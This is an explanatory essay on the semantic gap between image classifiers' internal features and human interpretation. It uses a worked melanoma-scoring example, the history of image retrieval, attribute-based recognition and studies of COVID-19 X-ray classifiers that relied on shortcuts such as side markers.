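# The semantic gap between model predictions and human interpretation in image classification

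## How a classifier and an expert each read an image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat", "school bus" or "melanoma". Most current classifiers are neural networks, so nobody writes the rules they use to choose a label. Engineers supply many correctly labelled pictures, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network's output mostly matches the labels. The resulting network can be very accurate, but it calculates with quantities that have no names, while a person judging the same picture uses features they can name, such as a ragged edge or a patch of blue in a brown mole. Researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap. It matters in practice when someone must decide whether to act on a label, because the classifier may have chosen that label, right or wrong, for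 a reason that an expert would reject at once if anyone could state it.

### From pixels to a score

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet classifiers, which take a square of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 150,528 numbers.

The first layer of the network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A filter with negative weights on its left side and positive ones on its right gives a large result where a dark area lies to the left of a light one. The results for one filter, laid out by position, form a feature map, a coarse picture of where one pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, so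 it responds to combinations of patterns, and later layers do the same with the maps they receive. In the 50-layer ResNet, the maps shrink from 112 by 112 positions to 7 by 7, while their number grows from 64 to 2,048. The network then averages each of the last maps over its 49 positions, and the resulting 2,048 numbers are the final feature vector. They record how strongly each pattern occurred in the picture as a whole, but not where it occurred.

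What remains is short. For every class the network holds one weight per feature, and it computes a weighted sum. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write this step as

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

where $F_k$ is the value of feature $k$, $w_k^c$ is the weight of that feature for class $c$, and $S_c$ is the sum for the class. A sum can be any number, positive or negative. A last formula, the softmax, turns the sums into scores between 0 and 1:

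$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. The ResNets of He and colleagues compute a thousand such sums, one for each category in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1.28 million training photographs. Newer designs build their features differently but share the same two-part layout. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes visual recognition models as a feature extractor followed by a classifier head.

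An invented example with three features and two classes shows the entire last step. A skin-lesion classifier receives a photograph and computes the feature vector (2.0, 0.5, 1.0).

| | Value | Weight for melanoma | Weight for benign mole | Product for melanoma | Product for benign mole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
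| Feature 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Sum | | | | 2.8 | 0.4 |

The exponential of 2.8 is about 16.44 and that of 0.4 is about 1.49. Dividing 16.44 by the total of 17.94 gives 0.92, so the classifier returns "melanoma, 0.92".

With two classes, this score depends only on the difference between the two sums, here 2.4. A second lesion with feature values 0, 0 and 3.0 has sums of 1.8 and −0.6, which are also 2.4 apart, so it also gets "melanoma, 0.92", although the feature that contributed most to the first lesion's score is absent from the second. A doctor therefore can't tell from the score why the classifier chose melanoma, or even which features produced the score. The score also doesn't show whether the image is of a lesion at all. A photograph of a coffee cup would still be scored as some mixture of melanoma and benign mole, because there are no other classes and the scores have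 to add up to 1. Somebody has to check against biopsies whether 92 in 100 lesions with a score of 0.92 are melanoma, and even if they are, a doctor would know how often the classifier is right without knowing why.

### What a dermatologist looks for

Doctors have a checklist for the same task, the ABCDE rule. A group at New York University introduced the first four letters in 1985, according to *Towards the automatic detection of skin lesion shape asymmetry*. Before the 1980s, diagnosis relied on gross signs such as ulceration or bleeding, and *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma* describes the four criteria as the first attempt to put the earlier signs into a mnemonic, for lay people as well as physicians. *Head and Neck Melanoma* gives the current five:

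- Asymmetry: one half of the lesion does not match the other.
- Border: the edge is ragged, notched or blurred.
- Colour: the pigment is uneven, with shades of tan, brown or black; white, red or blue is a particular concern.
- Diameter: the lesion is more than 6 mm across, though some melanomas are smaller.
- Evolution: the lesion changes over time.

Experts can also score these findings. In the scored version that *A Comparison of Skin Lesions' Diagnoses* describes, a lesion gets up to two points for asymmetry along two perpendicular axes and one point for each of six listed colours present. The dermatologist's reading may well end in a sum, like the classifier's, but each term in it is a named feature, such as the lesion's edge, that a second dermatologist can examine and score differently.

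The ABCDE rule does not capture everything an expert does. Nodular melanomas and melanomas without pigment may show none of the classic signs. For these, *Head and Neck Melanoma* points to the "ugly duckling" sign, a lesion that looks different from the patient's others. Recognizing it requires seeing the rest of the patient's skin. Judging evolution requires an earlier picture or the patient's memory. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Skin Lesion Classification* (2025), which estimates the ABCDE findings from images, covers the other four and leaves evolution to future work. For diameter, *MelanomaNet* (2025), a classifier that displays ABCDE measurements next to its prediction, flags lesions wider than 114 pixels, which corresponds to a fixed number of millimetres only if every photograph has the same magnification.

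### Why a feature need not be a finding

Nothing in the training makes feature 1 in the invented classifier correspond to a finding such as border irregularity. *SketchXplain* (2026), which presents a system that explains classifiers with sketches, used 11,720 skin-lesion images from the public collection HAM10000. The images came with diagnoses but no labels for the ABCD findings, so the developers had to estimate those separately with simple image processing. Training on diagnoses alone corrects a network for missing a melanoma but not for missing a ragged edge. If ragged edges help to predict the diagnosis, one feature may come to track them, but the same information may also be spread across many features or share a feature with something unrelated.

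Accuracy cannot show which of these has happened. Suppose feature 1 did measure border irregularity and feature 2 evenness of colour. A second classifier could replace the two with their sum (2.5) and their difference (1.5), with weights of 0.4 and 0.8 for melanoma and 0.45 and −0.35 for benign mole, and leave feature 3 unchanged. The class sums are again 2.8 and 0.4, and the two classifiers will agree on every other image because the new weights exactly undo the mixing. They are therefore equally accurate, but clinicians do not use "irregularity plus evenness" as a finding.

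Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit (one coordinate of a layer's output), then did the same for random mixtures of units. Both kinds of collection looked equally coherent. In a network for handwritten digits, a random mixture would pick out digits with a similar loop or stroke. They concluded that meaning belongs to the space of features as a whole rather than to individual units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) instead measures how well the image regions that activate a unit overlap with regions showing a named concept. Scrambling the units of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with a random rotation significantly reduced the match with named concepts. This is better evidence than how coherent the collections looked, since people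 readily find a common theme in almost any row of pictures. It means that training favours nameable units to some extent, although the arithmetic does not require it, and a particular unit may still match no named concept.

Some clearly have none. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on a mixture of bird species and car models, using a design that describes each class by at most five features, each either present in the description or absent. Individual features still responded to both birds and cars. The mixture may encourage this, because the network has fewer features than classes and has to share them, but the researchers found similar behaviour on ordinary collections, including ImageNet. Such a unit is called polysemantic. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this can arise. A network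 may represent more features than it has dimensions, or it may only have rotated its features away from the individual units, much as the sum and difference did above.

### Features, concepts and kinds of explanation

*Semantic Match* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes low-level features, which are single entries in the input, from high-level features, which are patterns over a group of entries. In a patient's record, a low-level feature such as a systolic blood pressure of 180 is informative on its own. The colour value of one pixel in an image is not, because it could belong to anything. Only patterns of pixels carry meaning, and the three features of the invented classifier are such patterns.

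A concept is a property of an image that people can recognise and name, such as "striped" or "irregular border". Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, also counts units of information that have no natural human description. In the narrower sense, a high-level feature may or may not correspond to a concept, and a single photograph may have no feature that corresponds to a concept such as evolution.

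A post-hoc explanation is computed for a finished model without changing it. A built-in explanation comes from a model whose own steps people are supposed to be able to follow. Cinà and colleagues give decision trees and linear regression as examples. The last step of the lesion classifier is also a linear model. Feature 1 contributes 2.2 to melanoma's winning margin of 2.4, feature 2 subtracts 0.6, and feature 3 adds 0.8. A built-in explanation like this can be of little use to a dermatologist, who can check the arithmetic and see that feature 1 mattered most but can't tell what feature 1 is.

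Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one case, such as why this lesion got 0.92, and a global one covers what the classifier relies on in general. Wan and colleagues add an intermediate level for a class or a concept, and note that clinicians typically want local explanations. Inferring a global explanation from a local one is risky. An observer who saw only the first lesion might conclude that the classifier calls things melanoma because of feature 1, but the second lesion, with values of 0, 0 and 3.0, refutes that.

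### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be good in two different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Their paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, is about language software, but the terms apply equally well to images.

The lesion classifier's list of contributions (2.2, −0.6, 0.8) is faithful because it is exactly what the last step computed, but it is not plausible because no doctor would find it persuasive. The ABCDE measurements in *MelanomaNet* are a plausible explanation of the prediction, but they are not guaranteed to be faithful. A dermatologist can read them at a glance, and they may describe the lesion correctly. However, they come from conventional image-processing routines that separate the lesion from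 the skin by brightness, compare its halves and group its colours. These routines work on the photograph and not on the network's features, so the measurements would be the same even if the network had completely different weights.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider this combination potentially the worst case because the reader believes the stated reasons and acts on them. Their example is a judge who consults a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right can only measure plausibility, since anyone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

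An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. In one thought experiment, a text classifier's explanations highlight meaningful words at random when its answer is correct and punctuation marks at random when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their performance would improve, even though every explanation misstated what the model had done.

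The same caution applies to built-in explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the faithfulness of these explanations should be checked, not assumed from the model's design. They do not expect any method to pass such checks completely, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information by definition. They propose judging faithfulness by degree instead, and the degree might differ between models, tasks, or groups of similar inputs.

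## Where the term comes from and what it has meant in computer vision

Researchers in computer vision first discussed the semantic gap as a problem of image search. In the 1990s, digital cameras and the web produced far more pictures than anyone could label by hand, so researchers tried to search them by content. A user supplied an example picture or a sketch, and the program returned the pictures with the most similar colours, textures and shapes. *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years* (Smeulders, Worring and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 200 publications on this method and attributed most of the disappointments with early systems to a failure to recognise the semantic gap. Later work on image search usually starts from its definition of the gap.

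### The semantic gap and the sensory gap

Smeulders and colleagues define the semantic gap as a "lack of coincidence" between the information that a program can extract from a picture and the interpretation the picture has "for a user in a given situation". The user wants pictures with a similar meaning, but the program can only find pictures with similar data. How much this matters depends on the search. They point out that looking for a sunset may amount to looking for a large orange disc near the centre of the picture, which a simple colour feature can find. Looking for a lamp is much harder because lamps come in so many designs.

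The words "in a given situation" mean that the gap depends on what the user wants as well as on the features. Suppose two people submit the same photograph of a sunset to the same program, one to find more sunsets and the other to find more pictures of that beach. The orange disc is a good feature for the first search but useless for the second.

The sensory gap is the difference between an object in the world and the information in a recording of it. Two different solid objects can produce identical photographs, and shadows, the camera's position or something in the foreground may hide the features that distinguish them. If a mug's handle points away from the camera, neither a person nor a program can tell the mug from a beaker in the photograph.

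A sensory gap also makes it hard to judge a mole's diameter, or how it has changed, from a single photograph. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the photograph lacks the information that a ruler next to the mole or an earlier photograph would provide.

Smeulders and colleagues also claim that the semantic gap is usually smaller in narrow image domains than in broad ones. In a narrow domain, the pictures vary in limited and predictable ways; their example is a set of faces photographed from the front against a clear background. In a broad domain, such as all the images on the internet, pictures with the same meaning can differ without limit. For example, a program searching for one person's face in passport photographs can compare the distance between the eyes or the shape of the jaw almost directly. In photographs of crowds, these measurements change whenever the person turns or steps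 into the shade, so similar numbers no longer indicate the same face.

The review also considered machine learning inevitable and predicted that it would succeed first with large, labelled collections in narrow domains, then in broader domains as the collections grew.

### Stages between pixels and meaning

The gap between data and meaning is hard to work on as a single problem because it covers so many different failures. In *Mind the Gap*, Hare, Lewis and colleagues divided it into smaller gaps between five levels of description, illustrated with a photograph of a wolf.

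| Level | In the wolf photograph |
|---|---|
| Raw image | The pixels |
| Descriptors (features) | Colour histograms, segmented patches and similar measurements |
| Objects | Combinations of descriptors that typically occur together |
| Labels | "Wolf", "road", "snow" |
| Full meaning | A wolf on a road with snow beside it, in Yosemite National Park in January 2004 |

Some researchers suggest dividing the semantic gap into two main parts, the gap between image descriptors and labels and the gap between labels and full meaning. A program might correctly label the people and buildings in a photograph, but its labels might not show that the scene is a demonstration involving police and students. Occasionally a program can close both gaps. For example, a robot that sorts parts on a conveyor belt may need only the name and position of each part.

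Most of the research they reviewed dealt with the step from descriptors to labels, but most users asked for things that labels alone could not identify. In one study of requests to film archives, 68% included at least one unique item, such as a particular driver winning a particular race. Another user asked for a photograph of a 1950s fridge, which the archive found because a written record gave the date and the model. Others wanted the first or last time something happened, which is not visible in any picture. One user asked for George V's coronation without the procession or any royals. A program that labelled every fridge and crown correctly would still need written records to answer most of these requests.

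Hare and colleagues also tested their own method for the step from descriptors to labels. It described each picture only by a 64-bin histogram, which counts how many pixels fall into each range of colours. They compared it with a well-known program that matched segmented regions of the picture to words. At the same recall (the share of relevant pictures found), the histogram method had higher precision (the share of returned pictures that were relevant) for nine of the best query words. For "snow" its precision was 0.54, against 0.17 for the program. Since the histogram contains no shapes or positions, the method presumably found snow by its whiteness. The researchers took the result as a sign of how simple the test collection was.

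### Comparing users with computers, and with each other

Bahmanyar, Murillo Montes de Oca and Datcu, in *The Semantic Gap* (2015), tried to measure the gap directly. They cut a satellite image of the area north of Munich into 323 overlapping patches and recruited two groups of eight people, each of which labelled every patch once. The participants chose from 18 labels, such as "agricultural field" and "grass", and estimated how much of the patch each label covered. The researchers also made a reference annotation with the help of Google Earth. For the computer's side, they extracted colour, texture and edge features and used k-means, a standard algorithm, to group similar features into 18 clusters.

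This gave two distributions for each patch $i$, the shares $L_i(x)$ that people assigned to the labels and the shares $C_i(x)$ that fell into the clusters. The measure of the gap was the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_x L_i(x)\ln\frac{L_i(x)}{C_i(x)} + \sum_x C_i(x)\ln\frac{C_i(x)}{L_i(x)}\right]$$

$D$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. If people divide a patch into 70% forest and 30% road while the algorithm splits it evenly between two clusters, $D$ is about 0.085.

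This measure can miss differences in meaning because it compares the proportions into which people and programs divide a patch. Clusters have no names, so the researchers rearranged them to fit the people's labels as closely as possible. In the example, any two clusters with shares of 70% and 30% would bring $D$ down to zero, even if one grouped bright pixels and the other dark ones.

The comparison among people is more informative because they all used the same labels. They agreed fairly well on how to divide up a patch but much less on what to call the parts. The two groups differed from each other more than either differed from the reference annotation. Participants had trouble telling "agricultural field", "crop" and "grass" apart, partly because the labels were hard to define and partly because the resolution was too low, which is a sensory gap. Bahmanyar and colleagues call the disagreement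 over names a "linguistic semantic gap", and they cite earlier research in which two people spontaneously chose the same word for an object less than 20% of the time. This complicates any plan to close the semantic gap by training on people's labels, because a program that reproduced one group's labels perfectly would still disagree with the other group.

### How many concepts would be enough?

If programs lack concepts, one remedy is to supply them one by one. Several groups built concept detectors, programs that score a video clip for a single concept such as "outdoors", "face" or "building". A user's request could then become a combination of these scores. *Learned Lexicon-Driven Interactive Video Retrieval* (2006) described its collection of 101 detectors as unprecedented.

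Hauptmann, Yan and Lin (2007), in *How many high-level concepts will fill the semantic gap in news video retrieval?*, estimated how many concepts this approach would need. They took news video that people had annotated with 300 concepts and simulated searches with detectors of varying accuracy. Extrapolating from the results, they concluded that fewer than 5,000 concepts would probably be enough to make searching broadcast news about as accurate as searching for text on the web.

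The estimate allowed for poor detectors, assuming a mean average precision of only 10%. Average precision is higher when the correct clips appear nearer the top of a ranked list. A detector for "building" would score 10% if only every tenth clip in its list showed a building. Such a detector is nearly useless alone, but the combined results from many weak detectors can single out a clip.

The estimate comes from a simulation that extends results for 300 concepts to more than ten times as many, and it applies to broadcast news, which is much narrower than the internet. It also depends on what counts as filling the gap. Hauptmann and colleagues used the accuracy of text search as their standard, so the gap would be filled when users got the clips they wanted. By that standard, it doesn't matter whether a detector for "building" responds to buildings or to something that often accompanies them,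 as long as the search works.

### Pavlidis's objection

Theo Pavlidis took up image retrieval after his dog died and his wife asked him to find all their pictures of the dog among several thousand, most of them unlabelled. No available program could do it. *Limitations of Content-based Image Retrieval* (Pavlidis, 2008) argues that a "semantic abyss" separates pixel values from interpretation, and that colour histograms provide no semantic information.

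One of his demonstrations uses a photograph of a dog, a brightened copy of it and a third picture. Any person would pair the photograph with its copy. But with one set of features, the distance between the photograph and its copy was 25, while the distance between the copy and the third picture was 0. With a second set, the distances were 42 and 23, so the copy was again closer to the third picture.

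He backs this up with a counting argument. A picture with $A$ pixels and $L$ possible brightness levels can take $L^A$ forms, but there are fewer than $A^L$ possible histograms. Even for a tiny picture with 100 pixels and four levels, that is more than $10^{60}$ pictures against fewer than 100 million histograms, so huge numbers of different pictures must share a histogram. Such collisions are rare in a small test collection, where a method can look impressive, but become common as the collection grows. Pavlidis compares this to indexing texts by the first three letters of each word. In a collection of articles about food, "app" reliably finds apples, but in a general collection it also finds "application" and "apparel".

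The counting argument alone would count against any classifier, since even a good one must give the same label to huge numbers of different pictures, such as all pictures of dogs. Grouping different pictures together does harm only when their meanings differ. The problem with histograms is that nothing makes pictures with the same histogram share a meaning. Sometimes they do, as with snow and sunsets, so it is too strong to say that histograms carry "no semantic information at all". But how much they carry depends on what else is in the collection, which is also how Hare and colleagues interpreted their own success with colour.

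Pavlidis thought progress required a classifier that could tell that two dissimilar photographs both contained a dog. Until one existed, he recommended working on specific applications for which people could design meaningful features.

### Recognition through named attributes

A year later, two groups proposed putting a layer of named properties, called attributes, such as "striped" or "furry", between the features and the label. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used attributes to recognise animals for which the program had no training pictures. The program first learns to detect attributes from pictures of other animals. A person then lists the new animal's attributes, and the program looks for pictures that match. For instance, if it has learned stripes from tigers and hooves from horses, it may be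 able to recognise a zebra from a description.

Their collection, Animals with Attributes, contains 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, according to ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*. It has values for 85 attributes for each kind of animal rather than each picture, so a picture of a zebra's head behind a bush has the same values as a picture of the whole animal. Because an attribute is sometimes out of sight, a detector trained in this way may learn to recognise what usually accompanies it.

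Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, examined this problem with labels for individual objects. In their training pictures of objects such as cars, buses and trains, those with wheels were nearly always metallic, and the correlation between "wheel" and "metallic" was 0.71. A detector could score well on "wheel" by responding to metal, but it would then fail on a wooden carriage. In a second collection that included carriages, the true correlation was only 0.17, but the detectors' outputs for the two attributes still correlated at 0.56.

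To fix this, the researchers chose features that distinguish cars with visible wheels from cars without them, and did the same within each other class. Since all the cars are metallic, metal can't be used to tell the two groups apart. This reduced the correlation between the outputs to 0.28, which is much better but still above the true value.

Farhadi and colleagues also found that named attributes were often not enough to identify an object. Even when people supplied the attribute labels instead of a detector, a simple classifier identified the class only 74% of the time, because a cat and a dog may share every attribute on the list. To compensate, they added 1,000 "discriminative" attributes, which are splits such as "cats and dogs have it but sheep and horses don't" that the program can compute but nobody has a name for. Eight years later, *Learning Discriminative Latent Attributes for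 Zero-Shot Classification* (2017) observed that few researchers had checked whether attributes designed by people could tell classes apart, and proposed learning a new set from the data. A longer list of named attributes might also have helped, but both groups used unnamed features to improve classification.

### Deep networks and the return to image search

Deep networks do without the list of names and learn all their features from labelled pictures. They also largely meet Pavlidis's requirement. Training corrects a network whenever it gives two photographs of dogs different labels, so the images it treats as alike have to be ones that share a label, which is not true of a histogram.

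*Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era* (Barz and Denzler, 2020) traces how this affected image search. From 2003, programs described a picture by counting small local patterns, much as a text search counts words. In 2014, researchers found that they could compare pictures using the feature vector from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Soon afterwards they began training networks for search itself, for example by adjusting the weights until two photographs of the same landmark had more similar features than photographs of different landmarks. Learned features then clearly outperformed the best hand-made ones for the first time.

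That success was in instance retrieval, finding other pictures of the same object, such as a particular building in Oxford. In semantic retrieval, the user wants other pictures of the same category, which might be an activity or a mood. Barz and Denzler ran a series of milestone methods on both tasks. They tested instance retrieval on a revised collection of photographs of Oxford buildings, and semantic retrieval on 25,000 Flickr photographs annotated with 25 concepts such as "lake", "sunset" and "portrait". The semantic queries were the 3,054 photographs with exactly one of these concepts, and a result counted as correct if it shared that concept.

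Performance on the Oxford buildings rose steadily from method to method, while performance on the Flickr photographs fell slightly. They attribute this to researchers having tuned the features to the fine visual details that distinguish one building from another, which are of little use for recognising lakes in general. They conclude that the semantic gap has become "larger" despite the apparent advances.

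The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that features can get better at one kind of search and worse at another, as one would expect if the gap depends on what the user wants. It doesn't show that learned features in general are further from human meaning than histograms were, since all the methods compared were based on deep networks and the later ones were designed for a different goal. The comparison also ends in 2020, so it can't show how well more recent general-purpose models would do. On the other hand, the semantic test was easy. Sharing a label like "lake" reaches only the fourth of the five levels that Hare and colleagues distinguish, and a user looking for a melancholy picture of a lake would need more.

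### Three present uses of the term

People now use "semantic gap" for at least three different mismatches, so the claim that accurate deep networks have closed the gap has to be assessed separately for each.

The term originally referred to a mismatch between a picture's features and what the picture means to a user. In that sense, the claim is partly right. When the user only wants a label from a fixed list, and the pictures resemble the training pictures, an accurate classifier does most of what the user needs. The gap between descriptors and labels, which researchers worked on for years, is now much smaller. But accuracy on a list of labels is little evidence of how well a classifier can handle requests that go beyond the list, such as those for the 1950s fridge or the demonstration. Some of these requests depend on facts that are not in the picture. And where people disagree about the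 labels, as they did over the fields near Munich, accuracy only measures agreement with whoever labelled the test pictures.

The term can also apply when a classifier reaches a correct label through features people would not use. A search for sunsets that returns sunsets succeeds in the original sense, but a gap remains in this second sense because the program responds to an orange disc and would presumably also respond to an orange on a table. High accuracy is not evidence that this gap has closed. The "wheel" detector could be accurate on cars and buses because it responded to metal, and only a collection with wooden carriages would reveal this. There is also little reason to expect the gap to close by itself as accuracy improves, since Farhadi and colleagues had to add nameless features when the named ones did not separate the classes well enough.

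In the third use, the mismatch is between an explanation and what its reader takes it to mean. Suppose a program labels a picture "car" and gives the reason "has wheel". The explanation may be faithful, in that a high score from the wheel detector did produce the label, but a reader will think of a wheel when the detector may have responded to metal. Cinà and colleagues call the missing agreement "semantic match". Accuracy does not directly measure it, because accuracy compares labels with the truth and does not involve the explanation or the reader. A classifier could label every picture correctly while its users misunderstood every explanation. Conversely, a program that returns "sunset" whenever there is a large orange disc near the centre of the picture is easy to understand but will miss every sunset behind clouds.

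## What an expert needs in order to verify a prediction

A doctor who receives "melanoma, 0.92" from a classifier may want to verify the label, the reason for it, or the classifier itself. To verify the label, she needs to find out what the lesion is, usually by biopsy. To verify the reason, she needs to know which properties of the photograph produced the score and whether they are relevant to melanoma. To verify the classifier, she needs its record on many lesions from patients like hers.

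### Right labels, sound reasons and reliable models

Any one of these can hold while the other two fail. For example, a chest X-ray classifier might respond to the style of a letter printed in the corner of the film. In a hospital where the letter has nothing to do with disease, the classifier is unreliable and its reasons are bad, but it will still label some infected patients correctly by luck. In a hospital where the infectious ward has its own X-ray machine, which prints its own style of letter, the same classifier is nearly always right, so it is reliable for as long as that arrangement lasts. But if a patient with a broken rib has to use the ward's machine because the other one is busy, this reliable classifier will wrongly label him infected, and for a bad reason.

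A sound reason can also lead to a wrong label. In *Habitat Classification from Ground-Level Imagery Using Deep Neural Networks*, Shi, Norton and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise 18 types of British habitat in photographs. For one picture of neutral grassland, they computed a heatmap, which shows how much each region of an image contributed to the prediction. It suggested that their best type of classifier had relied on the vegetation across the whole scene, as an ecologist would, and very little on the surveyor and her equipment. The classifier still labelled the picture "improved grassland", a mistake it made on 34% of the neutral grassland pictures in the test. The two habitats are hard to tell apart even in the field, but a land manager who trusted the wrong label might put fertiliser on species-rich grass. The heatmap shows only which regions contributed to the prediction,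 so the classifier may have used the vegetation in a way an ecologist would not. But good evidence often supports a wrong conclusion in medicine too, as when a mole with a ragged border and uneven colour turns out to be benign.

Doctors worry most about a right label with a bad reason, because nothing seems wrong until conditions change. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) call such a model "right for the wrong reason" in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*. The best-known example in chest X-rays comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

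### The COVID-19 classifiers that relied on shortcuts

In 2020, many researchers reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) investigated what such classifiers had learned. Developers had mostly released instructions for building their networks rather than the trained networks, and the same instructions can produce different networks. The team therefore built a representative classifier and audited hundreds of versions of it, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

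They suspected the training data. Developers had usually taken positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, and the team built the first of its two collections the same way. The positive images came from a repository of 408 X-rays gathered from figures in scientific publications and websites. The negative images came from 112,120 X-rays taken at a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as cropping or lettering, therefore predicted the label perfectly.

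The second collection drew on 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays. It looked much fairer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain and a single research team had published them. But the positive images came from several hospitals and the negative ones from only one, and the two sets dated from different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues trained classifiers on one collection, then tested them on unused X-rays from that collection and on X-rays from the other. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive X-ray gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Whichever collection they used for training, including the fairer-looking one, the AUC was above 0.99 on X-rays from the same sources but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other collection. The classifiers lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing.

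The team tested two other possible causes of this fall. One was that large networks may be especially prone to learning irrelevant details, but simpler networks did no better on new data. The other was that the label "COVID-19" might have meant different things in the two collections. Images chosen for a publication probably show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. The fall persisted when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

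To find out what the classifiers were using, the team computed heatmaps. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, or the image's edges. The team also trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a sign of COVID-19, but they also added and removed side markers and altered the images' edges.

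Finally, the team edited images by hand. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The classifier's odds of COVID-19 (the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, converted here from log odds) rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. In another image, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive X-rays, and the odds rose by a factor of about 700. In both experiments, the effect was significantly larger than that of 1,000 similar edits with random patches, so the disturbance alone does not explain it. These edits involved only a few images, but the results agree with the heatmaps and the fall in performance.

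A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no bearing on what the label means. Some shortcuts still work at a new hospital. The team found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-ray beam had passed through the body, in both collections. Differences in how patients were positioned also carried over. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from signs of disease. They inferred this rather than measured it, because nobody knows how much of the performance that remained at the new hospital was due to such shortcuts.

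*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a separate study, reached much the same conclusion about COVID-19 classifiers and unseen data sources. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness can act as shortcuts, since both depend on the machine and its settings. A radiologist can't cover up sharpness the way she could cover up the letters if she knew about them. Collecting more images does not necessarily help either, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*.

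### Why a label and a score are hard to check

Suppose one of these classifiers gives a radiologist the answer "COVID-19, 0.97". Everything that influenced the score is in the picture in front of her, including the letter in the corner, but she has no way of seeing that the letter mattered. The argument that the semantic gap blocks verification generalises from her position:

1. An expert can check a claim about the grounds of a prediction only if the claim is in terms of something she can observe.
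2. A label with a score contains no such claim about its grounds.
3. She can therefore only repeat the diagnosis herself or defer to the classifier.

The first premise is plausible, with one exception. A dermatologist can check "the border is ragged" by looking at the border, but she can't check "feature 1 contributed 2.2" that way. The exception is that a radiologist who suspects the letter could cover it and run the classifier again, even though nobody has claimed that the letter matters. But she would have to think of the letter first. DeGrave and colleagues needed heatmaps and image generators to find candidate features, and each generator took about a week to train.

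The second premise is true when a program gives only a label and a score, and explanations are meant to make it false. If the program adds "because the border is ragged", the dermatologist can check whether it is. However, she is checking the classifier's actual reason only if the explanation is faithful.

An expert can verify the label by repeating the diagnosis, and can reasonably defer to the model if somebody has verified it, but cannot verify the reason for the prediction. This is a problem even when the label is right because, as Borra and colleagues point out, clinicians cannot justify or contest a recommendation they don't understand. Still, if checks of the label and the model were good enough, the semantic gap would be much less of a problem in practice.

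### Is it enough to repeat the diagnosis?

An expert can often verify a prediction without knowing why the classifier made it. Anyone can see that the label "school bus" is wrong for a picture of a tabby cat. A radiologist can likewise read an X-ray first, compare her answer with the classifier's, and look again if they differ. This will catch any mistake that she is able to recognise.

Expert verification works badly when the classifier can detect something that the expert cannot. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* compared a classifier with seven radiologists. The test images included 38 X-rays that the original radiology reports had described as normal, although laboratory tests showed that the patients had COVID-19. The classifier labelled 17 of them correctly. Four of the radiologists recognised none, two recognised one each,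 and one recognised two, a total of four correct answers in 266 readings. The classifier also correctly cleared 96.6% of the uninfected patients in the full test, against 84.3% for the average radiologist, so it was not simply labelling every image positive.

A radiologist who verified those 17 labels by rereading the X-rays would have rejected nearly all of them. That would have been reasonable, because many COVID-19 classifiers relied on letters and arrows in the images. The developers report that heatmaps showed this classifier responding to lesions in the lungs. If it could have named a finding and marked its location, she could have looked for it on the X-ray. Without that, she could only have chosen between the two conflicting answers by their track records.

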